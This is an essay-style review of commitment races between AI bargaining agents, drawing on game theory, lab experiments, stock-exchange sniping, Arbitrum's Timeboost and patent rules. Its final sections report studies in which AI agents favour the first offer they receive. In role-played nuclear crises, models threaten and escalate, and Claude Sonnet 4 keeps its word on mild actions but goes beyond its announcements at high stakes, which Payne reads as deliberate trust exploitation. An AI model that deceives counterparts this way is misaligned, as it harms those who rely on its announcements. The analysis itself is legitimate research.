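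B can foresee this clause without reading it. If B looks, it gets a safe 40. If it posts a demand for 50 without looking, it gets 50, unless A's program demands 60 from everyone, in which case B gets nothing. If B puts the chance of that at q, committing blind gives it 50 × (1 − q) on average, which is more than 40 when q is below 20%. A harsher clause gives B more reason not to look. Suppose A demands 80 from readers, and q is now the chance that it also demands 80 from agents that haven't looked. B then gets only 20 by looking, so committing blind is better as long as q is below 60%.

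Without reading the log, B could also commit to a program that adjusts its demand, for example by demanding 50 and dropping to 40 if A's demand is incompatible. A can exploit this by adding a clause that demands 60 from any program that backs down. An AI that withdraws its demand when it discovers a conflict has the same weakness. Hiding whether B has read the log would not help, because the clause depends only on what B's program does.

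The agents might also coordinate without reading the log. Under some decision theories, an agent should treat its own choice as strong evidence of what a similar agent will choose. If A and B reason alike, B can demand 50 and be confident that A is doing the same. Two copies of one AI model might coordinate this way. Copies have trouble agreeing on who goes first, but they don't need to if both ask for half.

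DiGiovanni doubts that this would work between different systems. Two agents can share a decision theory and still model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their calculations. He expects clusters of similar reasoners whose members can accurately predict only each other. He concludes that none of the three methods guarantees compatible demands, but he rejects the stronger claims that clashes are inevitable or that rational agents must risk them.

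### Does the clause pay?

If B expects the clause and commits without reading the log, A gains nothing from it. If B does read the log, A does better by demanding 60 instead of 50 only if readers give way more than five times in six. The clause may even harm A, because B might demand 60 without looking and cause a clash. A would then be better off if B trusted it not to penalize readers. But B could check only by reading A's program, which B wants to avoid. A's developer could get around this by publishing a general promise, long before any negotiation, that its agents never penalize readers.

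Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested a similar situation with students in Copenhagen. Player B first decided whether to see player A's demand before making its own. A then demanded a share of 100 points, B made its demand, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. A learned of B's decision in one version of the game but not in another. Each student played 15 rounds in the same role, with a randomly chosen partner each time.

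When A could see whether B had chosen to look, B players chose not to look 71% of the time. This share rose from less than 40% at first to more than 85% towards the end. When A couldn't see B's choice, B players chose not to look only 18% of the time.

| | A demanded | B demanded | A earned | B earned | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B's decision visible, B didn't look** | 49.6 | 50.2 | 46.1 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
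| **B's decision visible, B looked** | 63.3 | 42.8 | 45.9 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| **B's decision hidden, B didn't look** | 59.9 | 49.0 | 23.8 | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| **B's decision hidden, B looked** | 59.9 | 43.6 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 80.3 |

When A players knew that B would see their demand, they asked for about 14 points more, as DiGiovanni's argument predicts. They earned no more, because B players often refused to settle for what was left. B players earned 15 points less on average. The experiment therefore gives stronger support to B's reason for not looking than to A's reason for the clause.

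Not looking helped B only when A knew about it. When A couldn't see whether B had looked, A still demanded about 60, and a B player who hadn't looked usually asked for about half, so most of these pairs got nothing.

These students had 15 rounds to learn, and an even split was the obvious target for anyone who couldn't see the other's demand. AI agents that meet once to divide something with no obvious halfway point would have neither advantage, so I expect blind commitments to clash more often between them than they did in Copenhagen.

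### Who can see that an agent has read the log?

If a log records who has read which entry and when, A can make its demand depend on that record. DiGiovanni points out that A doesn't need a conditional clause in its program, because it can watch the record until B looks and then lock in a program that always demands a lot. B can cite the record as evidence that it committed before reading anything. But the record is weaker evidence that B didn't look than that it did, because B could have read the entry through another account or heard about it from another agent.

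If reads are private, A can't make its demand depend on them. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that a player cannot end up worse off in equilibrium by becoming better informed if everyone else's information stays the same. A secret look at the log meets this condition. In the hidden version of the Copenhagen experiment, B players who looked earned 33.7, compared with 21.4 for those who didn't.

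Even when reads are private, A can guess that most agents read the log. If blind agents demand 50, A does better by demanding 60 than 50 when more than five in six agents read the entry and give way. Private reads therefore protect B from a clause aimed at readers, but they bring back the ordinary reward for posting first. Reads are roughly private on a log that anyone can download without an account, although the operator still sees the requests and could sell that information to A.

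It may also matter whether others can tell that an agent avoided information on purpose. In *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011) ran an experiment in which one player made a take-it-or-leave-it offer and could choose not to learn how much it was worth to the other player. In one version, attempts to learn this failed half the time, so the other player couldn't tell whether ignorance was deliberate. Players in that version accepted unfavorable offers significantly more often from ignorant proposers than from informed ones. This is only indirect evidence about logs, because the proposers were ignorant of the other player's payoffs rather than of a demand.

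A log could also deliver each entry to the agents it concerns and record that they received it. B could then no longer claim ignorance, so A's demand for 60 would work as long as it arrived before B had bound itself. In DiGiovanni's June 2026 bargaining model, agents can open and close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments, such as a connection to a trusted server. The model leaves open whether one agent can force another to verify its commitments.

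An agent might refuse to read the log to discourage another agent from committing first. Suppose B wants to bind itself to a 50-50 split, but its deposit won't clear for an hour. A could lock in a demand for 60 in the meantime, but it has reason to do so only if the demand might change what B does. B can try to remove that reason by not reading the log until its own commitment is ready. This is risky because A might do the same, and they could end up with incompatible commitments.

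Forced delivery would take away this option, but B could respond by binding itself before any entry can reach it, perhaps before it knows whom it will deal with. It could also bind itself to a program that ignores incoming messages. Forced delivery might therefore lead agents to commit even earlier, knowing less about the deal.

### Why DiGiovanni doesn't assume equilibrium

Game theorists would normally predict what A and B do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best reply to the other's actual strategy. DiGiovanni thinks this assumes too much here, because the agents could make so many different conditional commitments that each will be unsure what the other has chosen. They also have a reason to stay unsure, because an agent that learns enough to make the equilibrium prediction plausible may end up in an equilibrium that is worse for it.

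One objection is that agents could learn to predict each other from past behavior. DiGiovanni replies that an agent may have revised the beliefs behind its past choices, and that it often made those choices when the stakes were lower or protection against cheating was better. Another objection is that real behavior fits equilibrium models well, but he says people routinely depart from them even in simple games. He would start from what each agent might plausibly believe about the other and work out what it would then do. The 20% threshold above is an example because it depends only on B's belief about A.

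The Copenhagen results partly support him. As the students gained experience, their choices about whether to look came close to what equilibrium predicts. But equilibrium also predicts that an A player who knows that B will look demands at least 99 of the 100 points, and students in that position demanded about 63 on average. Agents that make thousands of small deals are in a similar position to these students. For two AIs that meet once over something large, I think DiGiovanni's approach is safer.

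### Refusing to reward whoever moved first

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky denies that a sensible agent needs to fear reading about a demand. In his view, such an agent doesn't reward a demand for coming first, and it refuses a greedy demand just often enough to make it unprofitable, as in the earlier dispute between demands of 50 and 55. If B considers 50 fair, it accepts a demand for 60 slightly less than five times in six. Posting earlier doesn't help A, because B's rule doesn't depend on when the demand appeared. The clause aimed at readers no longer helps A either, so B can read the log freely.

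The rule is to accept any demand x above 50 with a probability just under 50/x. Poulsen and Roos also ran a version of their game in which B always saw A's demand, and B's refusals came surprisingly close to this rule.

| A's demand | Refusals needed to make it no better than 50 | Refusals by B players | A's average at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 23% | 22% | 51 |
| 70 | 29% | 32% | 48 |
| 75 | 33% | 35% | 49 |
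| 80 | 38% | 70% | 24 |

The students were probably not choosing at random. Some refused greedy demands and others accepted them, but for an A player who didn't know which kind of partner it had, the effect was much the same as if B had chosen at random. Greedy demands therefore brought A players almost nothing extra, even though B had made no binding commitment.

The rule works by discouraging demands that haven't yet been made. An agent already bound to demand 60 won't change its demand, so refusing it only destroys value. Suppose some agents demand 60 only from those that always give way, while the rest demand 60 from everyone. An agent that always gives way gets 40 from both groups. An agent that follows the rule gets 50 from the first group and about 33 from the second, so it does better only if the first group makes up more than 40% of the agents it meets. Kokotajlo accepts that agents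 worthy of being called rational would probably handle these cases well, but he is less confident that the AIs people build will.

The rule also assumes that A cares equally about every unit. Suppose A needs 60 units to finish a project and has no use for fewer. Demanding 60 then succeeds five times in six, while an even split is worthless to it. In an earlier post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni argues more generally that agents with extreme enough preferences or beliefs may find the risk of conflict worth taking, even though conflict leaves all of them worse off.

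### Is there really any hurry?

Knight Lee's 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes before committing, as long as it doesn't look at the other side's commitment first. He sees only two deadlines, neither of them urgent. The agent must commit before it reads the other's commitment, and before it has put so much computation into its decision that others can no longer work out what it has committed to. On a log, B could think for an hour with the connection closed and then post. This works less well if the deal expires soon, or if the log enforces the earlier of two conflicting entries.

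Agents that commit without looking can still make overlapping demands, so Lee also proposes limiting the damage. Suppose each side has committed to taking 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each punishment shrinks the other side's share and so triggers more punishment, until both sides end up with 47%. An overlap of 2 points therefore destroys 6. In the 100-unit game, two demands for 60 would leave both agents with 20 instead of nothing.

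Three days after giving his solution a 75% chance of working, Lee reported a "potentially fatal flaw". An agent could make an exception to its policy and give way to anyone who became immovable without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception can't encourage anyone who doesn't know about it. But if many agents reason this way, those that commit rashly win after all. Lee now claims only that his scheme would stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

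### Deciding before learning anything

Under updateless decision theory, an agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything. Some supporters think this eliminates the race. If B would have chosen in advance to refuse a demand for 60, it still refuses after A has posted one, so A gains nothing by posting first. B also has no reason to avoid the log, since reading it can't change B's policy.

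DiGiovanni replies that such an agent still has to decide whether to act on what it reads, so it faces the same choice between fitting its demand to A's and holding firm. Martín Soto, who has written about the theory's limits, points out that the policy depends on the agent's initial beliefs. In the example above, an agent that initially thinks 60% of others can be deterred will refuse some demands, and one that initially thinks 20% can be will always give way. If the first agent is wrong and the true figure is 20%, it averages about 37 per deal instead of 40.

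The agent could plan from the start to soften if it finds that most others can't be deterred, but that would reward others for looking as if they can't be. Soto describes this as a trade-off between bargaining power and responding well to what others do. He thinks agents could manage the trade-off well in many practical cases, but that no method removes it for every possible set of starting beliefs. A fully updateless agent has in effect committed very early, when it knew least.

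### Making a clash cheaper

Safe Pareto improvements instead leave the agents' demands unchanged and make a clash less harmful. DiGiovanni's Taboo post calls them one of the most promising ways to limit the damage of conflict between AIs. One version, the renegotiation program, makes its usual demand. If it clashes with another renegotiation program, it proposes a less harmful outcome and accepts that outcome if the other side proposes it too. Against any other program, it behaves as it would have anyway.

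The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor AI. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but if the talks fail, each tries to take over without using the device.

In the 100-unit game, suppose A demands 50 and B demands 60. Each could fall back to what it would have got by giving in to the other's demand, which is 40 for A and 50 for B. They would then lose only the 10 units by which their demands overlap, instead of all 100. The Center reports that DiGiovanni and colleagues proved in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, agents would each prefer programs that leave nobody worse off than giving in completely. Each program offers a set of fallbacks, so the agents can settle on a shared one even if they prefer different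 ones.

A program that simply backs down invites the other side to demand more. A renegotiation program can avoid this by checking how the other program treats agents that don't renegotiate. Suppose B's program demands 50 and offers a fallback only to programs that demand the same from B as they would from an agent that didn't renegotiate. If A adds a clause demanding 60 from renegotiators and 50 from everyone else, its program fails this check and gets nothing. A renegotiation program also doesn't have to lower its demand, because the fallback can be something else, such as a takeover attempt without the doomsday device.

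The fallback can still tempt an agent to ask for more from everyone. Suppose B expects A to demand 50 nine times in ten and 40 otherwise, and each agent gets what it asks for when the demands fit. Without a fallback, a demand for 60 earns B 6 on average, while a demand for 50 guarantees it 50. With the fallback, a demand for 60 earns 51 on average. B would therefore raise its demand to 60 if it were almost sure that A took part, but not if it thought there was even a 3% chance that A didn't. B makes the same demand whether or not A takes part, so it satisfies the Center's first condition, participation independence. A stricter condition would require B to make the demand it would have made if it had known that A wouldn't take part. The Center has not settled whether agents also need to meet this stricter condition.

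The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, but on a log one can post first and try to influence the other. The Center says its unpublished work suggests that the main argument still holds without this assumption, but it still has to check the details. Each agent must also be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Readable code might make this possible, but an entry that binds a large language model to a sentence in English probably wouldn't.

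The proof also relies on each agent believing that others won't bargain harder against programs that offer a fallback. An agent that bargained harder would normally be disqualified from the fallback. But agents that avoid detailed information about each other, for fear of being exploited, may rely on cruder signals, such as whether the other agent uses safe Pareto improvements at all. They might then bargain harder against every agent that does. The Center also says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining aggressively.

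Hasty commitments could rule out renegotiation. An agent might post, "I demand 60 and ignore all offers to renegotiate", on the theory that responding to any offer means moving second. DiGiovanni is not persuaded, because this theory doesn't explain why learning about a fallback would leave the agent worse off. B's reason to avoid seeing A's demand isn't a reason to avoid seeing whether A offers a fallback. But B could check for a fallback without seeing the demand only if A's entry kept them separate.

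## What happened where the earliest public entry wins?

Stock exchanges, some blockchains and most patent offices rank competing claims by arrival time. Researchers have measured what people and machines do to arrive first, and who loses as a result. These systems can show whether a first-come rule leads to spending on speed, hasty entries or very unequal shares, but not how often two binding demands clash, because they work like a priority log, where the earlier claim beats the later one.

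| System | What people enter | What the earliest entry wins | What a later entry loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange | An order to buy or sell at a stated price | The trade | The trade |
| Blockchain that orders by arrival | A transaction | The first chance at a profitable trade | That chance, plus a small fee for the failed attempt |
| Patent office with a first-to-file rule | A patent application | The exclusive right to the invention | The patent, even if the later applicant invented first |

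### Microsecond races in London

A trader's public offer to sell a share at £10.00 binds her until she cancels it or somebody accepts. If news then makes the share worth £10.02, she hurries to cancel while others hurry to buy at the old price, and whoever's message reaches the exchange first wins. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping.

These races are hard to measure because ordinary market records contain only the orders that changed something, so they omit traders who arrived too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill solved this in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021) by using the London Stock Exchange's full message traffic, which includes every failed attempt to buy, sell or cancel and the exchange's reply that the attempt came too late. Their data covered the 350 largest companies on the exchange over nine weeks in autumn 2015. The sample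 held 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's summary of the study, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Races accounted for about 22% of trading in these shares, or 44% on the broadest definition, which counts rival messages up to three thousandths of a second apart.

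A typical race was worth only about £2 to the winner, but 537 races a day in a single company's shares add up to more than £1,000. In about a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost investors about £50 on every £1 million traded, because people who post offers set worse prices to cover what they lose to faster traders. They calculate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17%. They also estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in races across the world's stock markets, although this extrapolates from one exchange over nine weeks.

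Six firms won 82% of the races and also lost 87%, because they entered nearly every race. They accepted about 80% of the offers traded in races but had posted only about 42%. On balance, the fastest firms were accepting offers that other firms had posted.

This is good evidence for two of the four meanings of "intensify", spending on speed and unequal shares. The $5 billion is the size of the prize, not the amount spent, but Aquilina and colleagues list examples of the spending, including microwave links, undersea cables and space on the rooftops of exchanges. Within about a decade, traders went from measuring the race in thousandths of a second to millionths and then billionths.

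The comparison with a bargaining log is weaker in one respect. A sniper wins by accepting an offer before it can be withdrawn, whereas an agent that posts a demand for 60 wins only if the other side gives way. But an agent on a log could also be sniped. Suppose A binds itself to sell computing time for 50 to anyone who asks, and the market price then rises to 70. The fastest buyer gets a bargain, and A would have done better to wait. An agent that expects this may post less generous terms, as London's traders do.

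### From auctions to continuous trading in Taiwan

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argued in 2015 that the exchanges' own rules cause these races. An exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, however close together they are. Suppose ten equally fast firms see the same news at the same moment. One has an outdated offer to cancel, and the other nine want to accept it. Chance decides whose message arrives first, so the firm with the outdated offer loses nine times in ten. Faster equipment doesn't help it for long, because the other nine can buy it too.

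They proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval and then match them all at once at a single price. The firm then has time to withdraw its outdated offer. If it doesn't, the others have to outbid one another for the shares, which pushes the price up to its new value. A head start of ten microseconds still matters if news breaks in the last ten microseconds of an interval, but that is only 1/500,000 of a five-second interval.

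No large exchange has moved from continuous trading to such auctions, but the Taiwan Stock Exchange moved in the opposite direction. It had matched orders every five seconds since 2014 and switched to continuous trading on 23 March 2020. The timing was bad for researchers because the pandemic was disrupting markets everywhere. Taiwan's main index fell 3.7% that day, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*.

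Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, dealt with this by pairing each of Taiwan's 100 largest companies with a similar company in South Korea, which faced the pandemic at about the same time and in a similar way. They compared November 2019 to January 2020 with May to July 2020, leaving out the worst of the turmoil.

| Measure | Change in Taiwan relative to South Korea |
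|---|---|
| Losses of those who post offers when the price then moves against them | +36% |
| Their remaining costs and profits per trade | −11% |
| Total cost of trading for those who accept offers | +5% |
| Trading volume | +6% |
| Price volatility | +5% |

Budish, Cramton and Shim had predicted the result in the first row. Traders who post offers saved some money in other ways, perhaps because they no longer had to hold unwanted shares until the next auction. For the least traded third of the companies, these savings cancelled out the extra losses, and the cost of trading didn't change. Only one of four measures of price accuracy improved, so prices did not clearly become more accurate. Indriawan and colleagues think latency arbitrage explains the rise in volume, but their data contained no failed orders, so they could not count races directly.

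Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same event, reporting that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Indriawan and colleagues found that the gap widened and the number of shares on offer fell slightly. Their raw averages for Taiwan alone point in the same direction as their main result, so the comparison with Korea can't explain the disagreement. Their analysis deserves more weight because it uses a comparison market and several time windows, while Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with a commercial interest in the answer.

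More frequent auctions can improve a market, however. Between 2010 and 2014, the Taiwanese exchange shortened the interval between auctions in four steps, from 25 seconds to 5. Twu and Wang (2018) found in *Call auction frequency and market quality* that this improved the market overall. Perhaps most of the benefit of speed comes before the interval gets down to a few seconds, and shortening it further mainly helps the fastest traders.

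If so, an exchange still has little reason to stop at five seconds, because it earns fees on every trade and races generate trades. By 2021, only one American operator had approval to run auctions of this kind, on one of its smaller exchanges and alongside continuous trading. Critics in the industry also doubt that one exchange could change alone. One of them told Markets Media, a trade publication, that under the strictest reading of the proposal every exchange would need to hold its auctions at exactly the same moments. A commitment log might have both problems, since an operator paid per entry would profit from a race, and agents that disliked a slow log could post to a faster one.

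### Selling a head start on Arbitrum

Blockchains have had similar races. In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Philip Daian and colleagues described trading programs on Ethereum that spotted the same chance for profit and raised their fees to outbid each other for the earlier place in the next block. On networks that order transactions by arrival, programs compete on speed instead.

On Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, a single computer called the sequencer used to order transactions purely by arrival time. Traders could send many transactions for the same profit, hoping one would arrive first. From January to mid-April 2025, 13.8% of all transactions on the network failed, meaning the network processed them but they changed nothing. Failed transactions are the usual proxy for lost races, though some failed for other reasons.

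On 17 April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which sells a head start. Every minute, traders submit sealed bids for the following minute's "express lane", and the highest bidder wins it and pays the second-highest bid. The sequencer then delays everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds. The designers hoped that traders would compete through bids instead of through faster connections and large numbers of attempts, and that the profit would go to the organization that governs Arbitrum.

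Messias and Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, followed the system until April 2026, through 494,608 auctions and 48.5 million express-lane transactions. Three companies won 99.74% of the auctions. Selini Capital and Wintermute are trading firms, and Kairos buys the lane and resells access to it one transaction at a time. The typical auction had two bidders. The lane earned Arbitrum's governing organization about $7.1 million.

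In the express lane, 30.5% of transactions failed, compared with about 12% of ordinary ones. Messias and Torres conclude that Timeboost moved wasted attempts into the express lane instead of eliminating them. That may be too harsh, because the network's overall failure rate fell from 13.8% to 12.6%. But without a comparison network, we can't tell whether Timeboost caused the fall.

In one block, for example, Kairos sent six transactions through the lane for different customers. The first two succeeded and the other four failed. All six succeeded when Messias and Torres replayed each on its own at the start of the block, which suggests that the first two had used up the opportunity the others were after. Each failed transaction cost its sender little, but in the 100-unit game, both agents would lose the whole deal if they clashed.

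The price of the head start also fell once the main rivals stopped bidding against each other. In early 2026, Kairos introduced a service suited to Selini Capital and Wintermute, and both began buying access through it. Kairos then won about 91% of the auctions, and the price of a minute in the lane fell from its usual range of $10–$30 to less than $6.

The value of a head start is hard to judge in advance. In *TimeBoost*, Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) compared bids for each minute of fast-lane access with the profits traders then made. The bids predicted average profits over longer periods fairly well, but were a very noisy predictor of profits in any one minute. Winners also used the lane in only about 11% of the blocks they had paid for. A minute may be too long a unit to sell when most trading opportunities last a fraction of a second.

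A log's operator could sell a head start in the same way. Suppose it lasted long enough for the other agent to see the buyer's demand before posting its own. In the 100-unit game, the agent with the head start would get 60 and the other would get 40, so the head start would be worth 20 and both agents would bid 20. After the winner paid the operator, each agent would end up with 40, the same as in a race on a very fast log. But there would be no clashes, because both agents would know beforehand who was going first, and the 20 units lost to clashes in the race would go to the operator instead.

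Arbitrum's experience suggests that this would do more to reduce wasted money than to even out the shares. If A were the only serious bidder, it would get the head start for almost nothing and keep nearly all of its 60. If one company bought the head start for thousands of negotiations and resold it, the agents that could afford it would get the larger share every time.

### Patents for the first to file

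A patent race runs over months instead of microseconds, so it is a better test of whether people commit before they have finished thinking. Canada gave the patent to whoever had the idea first until 1989, and the United States did so until March 2013. Inventors could prove the date with laboratory notebooks or emails. Both countries then switched to giving priority to whoever filed first, as nearly all others already did. Under an exception in the American rule, an inventor who publishes the invention first usually keeps the right to it if they apply in time.

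In theory, a rule that the earliest public entry wins should make people hurry, and it may also discourage research. *The 2011 America Invents Act*, a theoretical paper, concludes that the US switch to first-to-file patents lowers research spending or leaves it unchanged, except in special cases.

Lo and Sutthiphisal (2009), in *Does it Matter Who Has the Right to Patent*, found that Canada's switch to a first-to-file patent rule neither stimulated research nor affected the overall number of patents, but it shifted ownership from independent inventors and small businesses towards large corporations. Abrams and Wagner (2013), in *Poisoning the Next Apple?*, examined more than a million patents, comparing Canada with the United States, which didn't switch until 2013. They estimate that Canada's switch reduced patents granted to individuals by about 14%.

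Abrams and Wagner also looked for signs of haste by measuring the length of patents and the sophistication of their vocabulary, reasoning that a hurried applicant would disclose less. They found no substantial change. This is weak evidence that inventors didn't hurry, because a lawyer can write a long and polished application for an invention that needed another six months of work.

The American evidence is mixed and harder to interpret. Lerner, Speen and Leamon (2015), in *The Leahy-Smith America Invents Act*, published by the Small Business Administration, had too little data from after the change to judge its effect. Later, Chakravarty, in *The America Invents Act and Innovation by Small Entities*, found that applications fell among all kinds of applicant after the reform, and that the gap between small and large applicants widened. But the number of citations per patent from later patents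 rose for small applicants relative to large ones. Han (2021), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of the America Invents Act*, found that small businesses also became relatively better at overcoming a first rejection by the patent office.

These results would fit if small applicants had stopped filing for their weaker ideas because they expected to lose the race or couldn't afford to enter it. One would expect different results if they had been rushing out half-finished inventions. A patent application in the United States cost between $6,000 and more than $19,000 in 2015. But the law that changed the US filing rule also made patents cheaper to challenge and gave small applicants discounts, so the studies can't fully isolate the filing rule's effect. Canada also changed other patent rules around the same time as its filing rule, though Abrams and Wagner ran checks for several of them.

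There is little direct evidence about timing. *The First Year of First-Inventor-to-File* (Burgy, 2014), a patent lawyer's review, notes that many applicants filed just before the new American rule took effect on 16 March 2013. They were hurrying to stay under the old rule, so this shows how people respond to a deadline, not how fast they file once the first application wins.

The old rule also rewarded waiting by making it less risky to file late, since an inventor could prove an early date afterwards. Chakravarty describes companies that took advantage of this by buying up patents, waiting until another company had filed for something similar or started making a product, and then demanding large royalties. An agent could do much the same if a log recognized private commitments that were proved later. The agent would stay silent until the other side had invested in the deal, then reveal that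 it had been bound to demand 60 all along. A rule that counts only the public entry prevents this, but it gives everyone a reason to enter early.

The patent studies provide almost no evidence about haste, because their measures of quality could easily have missed the problem. They mostly agree on unequal shares, and they suggest that small businesses' agents would lose out on a log. Large companies have patent lawyers on staff who can quickly turn an idea into an application, while an individual has to find and pay one. Posting a log entry would cost almost nothing, but working out a good demand takes computing time and information about the other side. A small business's agent would need longer to do that than a large company's, or would have to post a worse demand.

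## How do current AI agents handle speed and commitment?

Trading firms pay to be first because an exchange's rules reward it. AI agents that buy and negotiate in ordinary language could also reward speed, without anyone planning it, if they tend to accept the first offer they receive.

### Buying agents that take the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) measured this tendency in a simulated market built mostly at Microsoft. Some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers, and others ran restaurants or contracting firms. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent could search for businesses, message them, receive priced proposals and pay for one. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The team ran each experiment five times per model, using models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and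 GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and some smaller open models.

When the order of three identical businesses in the search results was varied, the strongest models chose each about equally often. But every model strongly favored the proposal that arrived first. Shopping agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It accepted 60% of first proposals and 13% of third ones, a ratio of about 4.5, compared with the usual 10 to 30 reported by Bansal and colleagues.

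They warn that businesses could then gain more from answering faster than from improving what they sell. Suppose one seller offers a job for 60 after one second and another offers the same job for 50 after five seconds. A buyer that takes the first offer nine times in ten pays 59 on average, so the second seller would gain more by answering faster than by cutting its price. But the businesses in the simulation didn't learn from one sale to the next, so the experiment measured the advantage of answering faster, not whether businesses would speed up to get it.

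Taking the first offer did the buyer no harm if the proposals were as alike as the three businesses in the search test. Better evidence of harm comes from a test in which shopping agents saw up to 100 search results instead of three. Customers did worse with more results, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to reason very little) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early, poor proposal, though they didn't test this explanation separately.

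In the 100-unit game, going first is an advantage because B's best option is to give way. A shopping agent has other sellers to choose from but stops looking. A log where many sellers post could therefore reward speed even if no seller has any power over the buyer.

The developers have since replaced all the leading models in this study, and it is unclear whether newer ones share the bias. The closest evidence from 2026 is about list order rather than arrival time. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had AI agents choose between pairs of software tools, mainly using two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. When the two listings were identical, the tool listed first led by about 72 percentage points, roughly 86% to 14%. Claude favored the second tool, though that result was exploratory. A log is also an ordered list, so some agents might favor the earliest entry even if they read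 all the entries at once.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Language models behaved much less agreeably when they role-played national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games between two rival nuclear powers. Eighteen games matched two different models, and three matched a model against a copy of itself.

Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side saw the other's announcement and action only on the next turn, as in a log that shows entries one round late. Payne gave every action a number from −95 to 1,000, which the models couldn't see, and counted an action as matching the announcement if their numbers were within 50 points.

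| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which the model reasoned explicitly about commitment | 85% | 62% | 71% |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Actions that went further than announced | 18% | 10% | 24% |
| Actions that fell short of the announcement | 11% | 15% | 26% |
| Average gap between action and announcement, in points | +27 | −8 | +14 |

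Claude's average doesn't show how its reliability varied with the severity of its actions. Its mild actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its middling actions and 60% of its most extreme ones went further than it had announced. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it when the stakes were high.

The scoring may explain part of it. The conventional actions are close together on the scale, so a side that announced military exercises (40 points) and then launched a full-scale assault (80 points) would count as keeping its word. Most nuclear options are at least 75 points apart, so going one step above the announced option usually counts as a breach.

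The models also made 285 explicit conditional threats ("if you do this, I will do that"), 241 of them by GPT-5.2. The other side de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of the threats, and otherwise held its position or escalated. We can't tell whether the threats had any effect without knowing how often the other side de-escalated when it hadn't been threatened.

No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times in about 650 decisions. Making an early demand of an agent like this would work very badly in the 100-unit game. If B accepted a demand for 60 only 27% of the time and otherwise let the deal fail, A would average about 16 by posting it.

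That could discourage agents from posting early demands, or it could produce many clashes if they posted them anyway. The games offer slight evidence of the second outcome. When Claude played itself, both sides had reputations for following through, and they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and a decisive result by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they avoided large escalations and played all 40 turns. Each pairing played only once, so these games show only that either escalation or restraint can follow when threats are believable.

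### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models in scenarios without a deadline and won six of eight in scenarios with one. Its average action rose from 78 points without a deadline to 200 with one. In one of the scenarios with a deadline, whoever controlled more territory on turn 15 won everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn and used a nuclear weapon, reasoning that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat".

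This fits the earlier model of a race in rounds, in which an agent with one round left is far more likely to post its demand if the fallback is nothing. It also means that a developer who tested an agent in negotiations without a tight deadline could badly misjudge how it would behave just before a deal expired. Payne acknowledges that his deadlines came with different stories, so he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

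### What a role-played crisis can show

The stories pushed the models towards confrontation. In one, both sides read that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. Another included a warning that allies would defect from a leader who backed down. Models that refused to concede after reading these instructions may simply have been playing the roles they were given.

The same problem affects what the models said about strategy. Payne reports that Gemini treated its reputation for unpredictability as a weapon, an idea he traces to Schelling. But Payne had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated that phrase in its private reasoning.

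Payne replies that the models received the same descriptions and behaved very differently, so the descriptions can't have determined the results. This is a fair answer to the claim that the models only imitated the Cold War, but it leaves open how any of them would act without such a description, for example when haggling over the price of computing time.

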